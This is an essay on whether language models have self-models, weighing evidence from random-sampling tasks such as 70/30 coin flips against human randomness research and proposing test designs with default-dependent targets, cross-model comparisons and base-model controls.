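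In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, Cappelen and Dever (2017) argue that an agent can act without any first-person belief. In their main example, François ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. They think three attitudes, none of which contains the thought "I am François", can fully explain this: he believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks.

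Cappelen and Dever describe several ways this could work. In one, each agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and it acts whenever an intention matches one of them. In another, a distracted executive has assistants who monitor his brain and bring him whatever he wants, so he doesn't need to keep track of where he is. They offer these as proof that such action is possible, not as a theory of how people act.

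A language model answering one prompt resembles the executive, with the decoder as its assistant. The network can produce only its own answer, so it doesn't have to identify itself as the system that should act.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes a case in which François and Anais have all the same impersonal beliefs and desires, but François ducks while Anais runs for help. Dilip Ninan objects that the inventory model doesn't explain this difference, because both of them are able to duck. Perry's defenders can explain it, because only François believes "I am François."

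This objection matters for the identity-leverage tasks in the Situational Awareness Dataset, where a model has to follow whichever instruction applies to an AI. The model could follow any of the instructions, but choosing the right one requires information about what it is. An ordinary output-control task has only one instruction, so the model doesn't have to choose.

Even if Perry is right, his argument doesn't give anti-imitation tasks any special importance. A model would need the same self-reference to follow an instruction to answer in French. And a model can represent itself as the one that has to answer without having any information about how often it says "heads". At most, following instructions requires a very small self-model, with no information about the model's default output distribution.

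### Thermostats and random-number functions

A thermostat uses information to control its output without having a self-model. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) discusses the idea of attributing beliefs to machines. One could say that a thermostat can believe the room is too cold, too warm or about right, but all three beliefs are about the room, not the thermostat itself.

A theorem about control systems leads to a similar conclusion. According to Conant and Ashby, anything that controls a system well has to act as a model of it. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that many artificial-life systems perform tasks with no apparent model. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates in response to sensory input.

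This result is far too weak to support the argument from success. The model that the observer finds may be trivial, and it is a model of the environment even if the agent is regulating its own internal state. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a system needs a model of itself to control itself.

A short computer program can pass a 70/30 test as reliably as any correct sampler. It generates a random number between 0 and 1, then prints "heads" if the number is below 0.7 and "tails" otherwise. The figure 0.7 both describes and determines the program's outputs, but we wouldn't normally say that the program has a model of itself.

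One can save the premise by restricting it to information about tendencies the system has independently of the instruction. Some simple machines still count as having self-models under this restriction. For example, some thermostats learn how quickly the heating system warms a house and switch it on early enough to reach the set temperature on time. If someone replaces the radiators, the stored rate becomes wrong and the heating comes on at the wrong time. A heating system with such a thermostat has a small operative self-model. The coin program doesn't, because it has no separate tendency for the figure 0.7 to describe.

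With this restriction, the last premise is true almost by definition, but an earlier step in the argument fails, because a model can pass without information about its own tendencies, either by producing random strings or through training on samples. Passing the usual tasks is therefore good evidence that a model can follow instructions well, but only weak evidence that it has a self-model.

### Failure as evidence against a self-model

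In the opposite argument, the models' failures show that they lack a self-model. Zhao and colleagues found that 10 of 11 models failed on every distribution when they gave one sample per call. One might think these models would have corrected their biases if they had information about them.

Even if the argument from success is sound, it doesn't follow that a model that fails lacks a self-model. That conclusion needs the further premise that any system with a self-model would pass. But people have self-models, and they are bad at producing random sequences.

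Wagenaar (1972), in *Generation of Random Sequences by Human Subjects*, reviewed 15 experiments in which adults tried to produce random series from between 2 and 26 options. Almost all of the experiments found systematic errors, and people usually switched between options too often. Only one experimenter reported participants who randomised well, and his participants had to stamp symbols on cards. Wagenaar suggests that some of them kept using the same stamp out of laziness, which would have cancelled out the usual tendency to switch.

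*Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum* (Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2024) found the same kind of error with more unusual targets. Participants were asked to say random heights of men or women in the United Kingdom, in one sequence with all heights equally likely and in the other following the real distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped.

Most participants changed their answers in the right direction when the target changed, but several gave bell-shaped sequences both times. The answers also depended on each other, and the table compares them with the same answers in shuffled order.

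| Measure | Participants | Shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the previous height | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Moved to an adjacent height | 22% | 7% |
| Changed direction | 47% | 65% |

The last two rows leave out repeated heights. So people could roughly follow a requested distribution without producing independent samples, much as some models do in batches.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that post-trained models also tend to avoid repeats when asked for a sequence of ten random whole numbers. People make the same error despite having self-models, so the error can't show that a system lacks one.

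### Why people fail

Researchers disagree about why people fail to produce random sequences. Wagenaar lists limited memory, poor attention, boredom and a mistaken idea of what random sequences look like as possible causes, and concludes that no experiment had decided between them. *Not That Bad After All* (1992) argues that people understand randomness better than researchers had believed, and that they alternate too much because they try to produce typical sequences. *An architecturally constrained model of random number generation* adds the possibility that people can't tell whether their own sequence is random enough.

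That last explanation attributes the failure to a gap in self-knowledge, but other explanations assume that people do use information about their outputs. Castillo and colleagues describe one account in which people follow learned routines and switch between them when their sequence seems too predictable. If that is right, people monitor themselves and still fail. Castillo and colleagues prefer a different explanation, in which people produce each item by moving a small step from the previous one and tend to keep moving in the same direction.

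People can also learn to respond more randomly. Neuringer (1986), in *Can People Behave "Randomly?"*, had seven students press two keys as randomly as possible. At first, all seven differed from a computer's random number generator on at least two of five statistics. They then received feedback after every 100 presses. After 166 to 483 rounds of feedback, none differed significantly from the generator on any of the five statistics.

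In a second experiment, four high-school students learned to match ten statistics. A stricter test still found too many extreme values, but further feedback removed that difference too. Neuringer concludes that random behaviour is a skill. He compares untrained people to people who have heard violin music but never held a violin. Their failure to play a concerto wouldn't show that they lack musical ability.

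The feedback also gave students information about their own tendencies. In the first experiment, the experimenter might tell a student that they weren't repeating keys often enough. The students had self-models throughout, but they may have lacked this information or enough practice using it.

Failure is strong evidence against a self-model only if systems with self-models rarely fail, but all 11 of Neuringer's participants failed before training. If 95% of systems with a self-model and all systems without one fail a task, a failure should lower an initial 50% estimate that a model has a self-model to only about 49%.

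The comparison with people is limited because a tester can run a model 200 times with no memory of earlier runs, but can't do this with a person. The human experiments are therefore closer to batch generation than to independent calls. There is also plenty of other evidence that people have self-models, and less that language models do. A model's failure might therefore reasonably count as slightly stronger evidence against a self-model than a person's failure would.

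### What a failure can show

A failure can still be evidence for the narrower claim that the model isn't using accurate information about one of its tendencies. Even this is uncertain, because the model might have accurate information about its default behavior but not about how to change it.

Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o can follow one part of an instruction and fail another. They told it to answer 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. In 200 calls, it answered 1 every time, so it avoided the middle options but failed to produce the even split. When they told it to always answer 5, it did.

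Missing knowledge doesn't seem to explain such failures well either. In their survey test, Jang and colleagues measured GPT-4o's error in describing how the public answered a question and its error when it answered as different people. The correlation between the two errors was only 0.008. This result concerns knowledge of other people rather than of the model itself, but it shows that poor sampling is a bad guide to what a model knows.

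### A target that depends on the model's default

A better test would require a fact about the model that isn't in the prompt and differs between models. For example, testers could measure how often a model answers "heads" when they ask it to flip a coin. In new calls, they would then tell it to answer "heads" half as often as it normally would, without telling it the measured rate.

| Default share of "heads" | Correct share | Required change in the logit gap |
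|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | −1.79 |
| 60% | 30% | −1.25 |
| 40% | 20% | −0.98 |

No fixed logit gap works for all three models, and no fixed change to the gap does either. A fixed change would work if the instruction were to halve the *odds* of "heads", because every model could then pass by lowering its gap by 0.69, without any information about its default.

If each model comes close to its own correct share, that is evidence for a self-model. If they all end up near the same share, they are probably relying on a general assumption. For instance, a model that assumed every coin flip was fair would aim for 25% regardless of its default.

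The test needs models with clearly different defaults, and such differences exist. *FLIPS* (2026) proposes identifying language models by the patterns in their pseudo-random sequences.

A model could still pass if its developers had trained it on this exact request. To check, testers could shift the model's default by training it on ordinary coin flips, without any examples of the new task, and then repeat the test. If the model's answers move to the new correct share, it is using current information about its default. If they stay at the old share, it may be using an outdated stored fact, or a fixed routine that never involved such a fact.

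### The same task for another model

Testers could also ask each of two models to answer "heads" half as often as the other would. Both models would receive the same records of how each had answered other questions.

If each model does better with its own default than the other model does with that same default, that favours a self-model and privileged access. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) suggests training a different model to predict the original model's responses as a similar control for its own experiments.

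If the models do equally well on both defaults, they are probably relying on the records or on general knowledge about language models. This would be evidence against privileged access but wouldn't rule out an operative self-model. The result would be clearer if both models also did no better than chance, as Song and colleagues found when models judged temperatures.

This design works poorly when two models have nearly the same default, because each can estimate the other's by relying on its own, and a real self-model would then give no visible advantage. If the defaults differ a lot, each model's habits may interfere with its estimate of the other's. Testers should therefore use several comparison models, including close relatives with measurably different defaults.

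A negative result on one task wouldn't rule out privileged access on others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that such access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

### Reasoning switched off

A model with reasoning switched on can write a random string or estimate its default output in words. If testers switch reasoning off and require a one-word answer, the model has to set the right probabilities directly.

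If a model passes an ordinary 70/30 test only when it can reason, that suggests it is carrying out a written procedure, and its reasoning would show whether the procedure used any information about its default. A model that passes without reasoning can't have written out a random string first, but it may have been trained on samples. Baldelli and colleagues switched off reasoning when they trained their models, so those models learned to produce the distributions directly.

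Switching off reasoning is therefore most useful when the target depends on the model's default. A model that passes such a task both with and without reasoning probably has information about its default that it can use immediately. If it passes only with reasoning, the reasoning text may show where the information came from. For example, the model might recall a published figure, or write out several imaginary coin flips and count them.

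A model's failure without reasoning is weak evidence about whether it has a self-model, since people can't produce a precise split on a single answer either.

### Base models as controls

Base models help to show how much of a result comes from continuing text. If a base model does as well on a task as its post-trained version, skills or self-information acquired in post-training are not needed to explain the result. If only the post-trained version passes, post-training made the difference, but it could have improved either instruction-following or self-modelling.

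A base model can come close to an even split without using the instruction, so hitting an even target may not show control. Uneven targets that change from test to test, such as 90/10 and then 10/90, would avoid this problem.

A base model may fail because it doesn't treat an instruction as something to follow, so testers could show it a record of results instead. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) gave models examples of random outcomes and tested how well their predictions matched the underlying bias. Base models generally did better than their instruction-tuned versions, and did best at biases of about 50% to 60%. If a base model can match a 70/30 split when shown a record of results but not when instructed to produce one, it can produce the probabilities but has trouble following the instruction.

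The base model's default is also a useful comparison when the task is to answer "heads" half as often as usual. Suppose a base model answers "heads" 60% of the time and its post-trained version 80%. If the post-trained model aims for 40%, it is using information that fits its current default. If it aims for 30%, it may be using information left over from before post-training, which would be an operative but outdated self-model.
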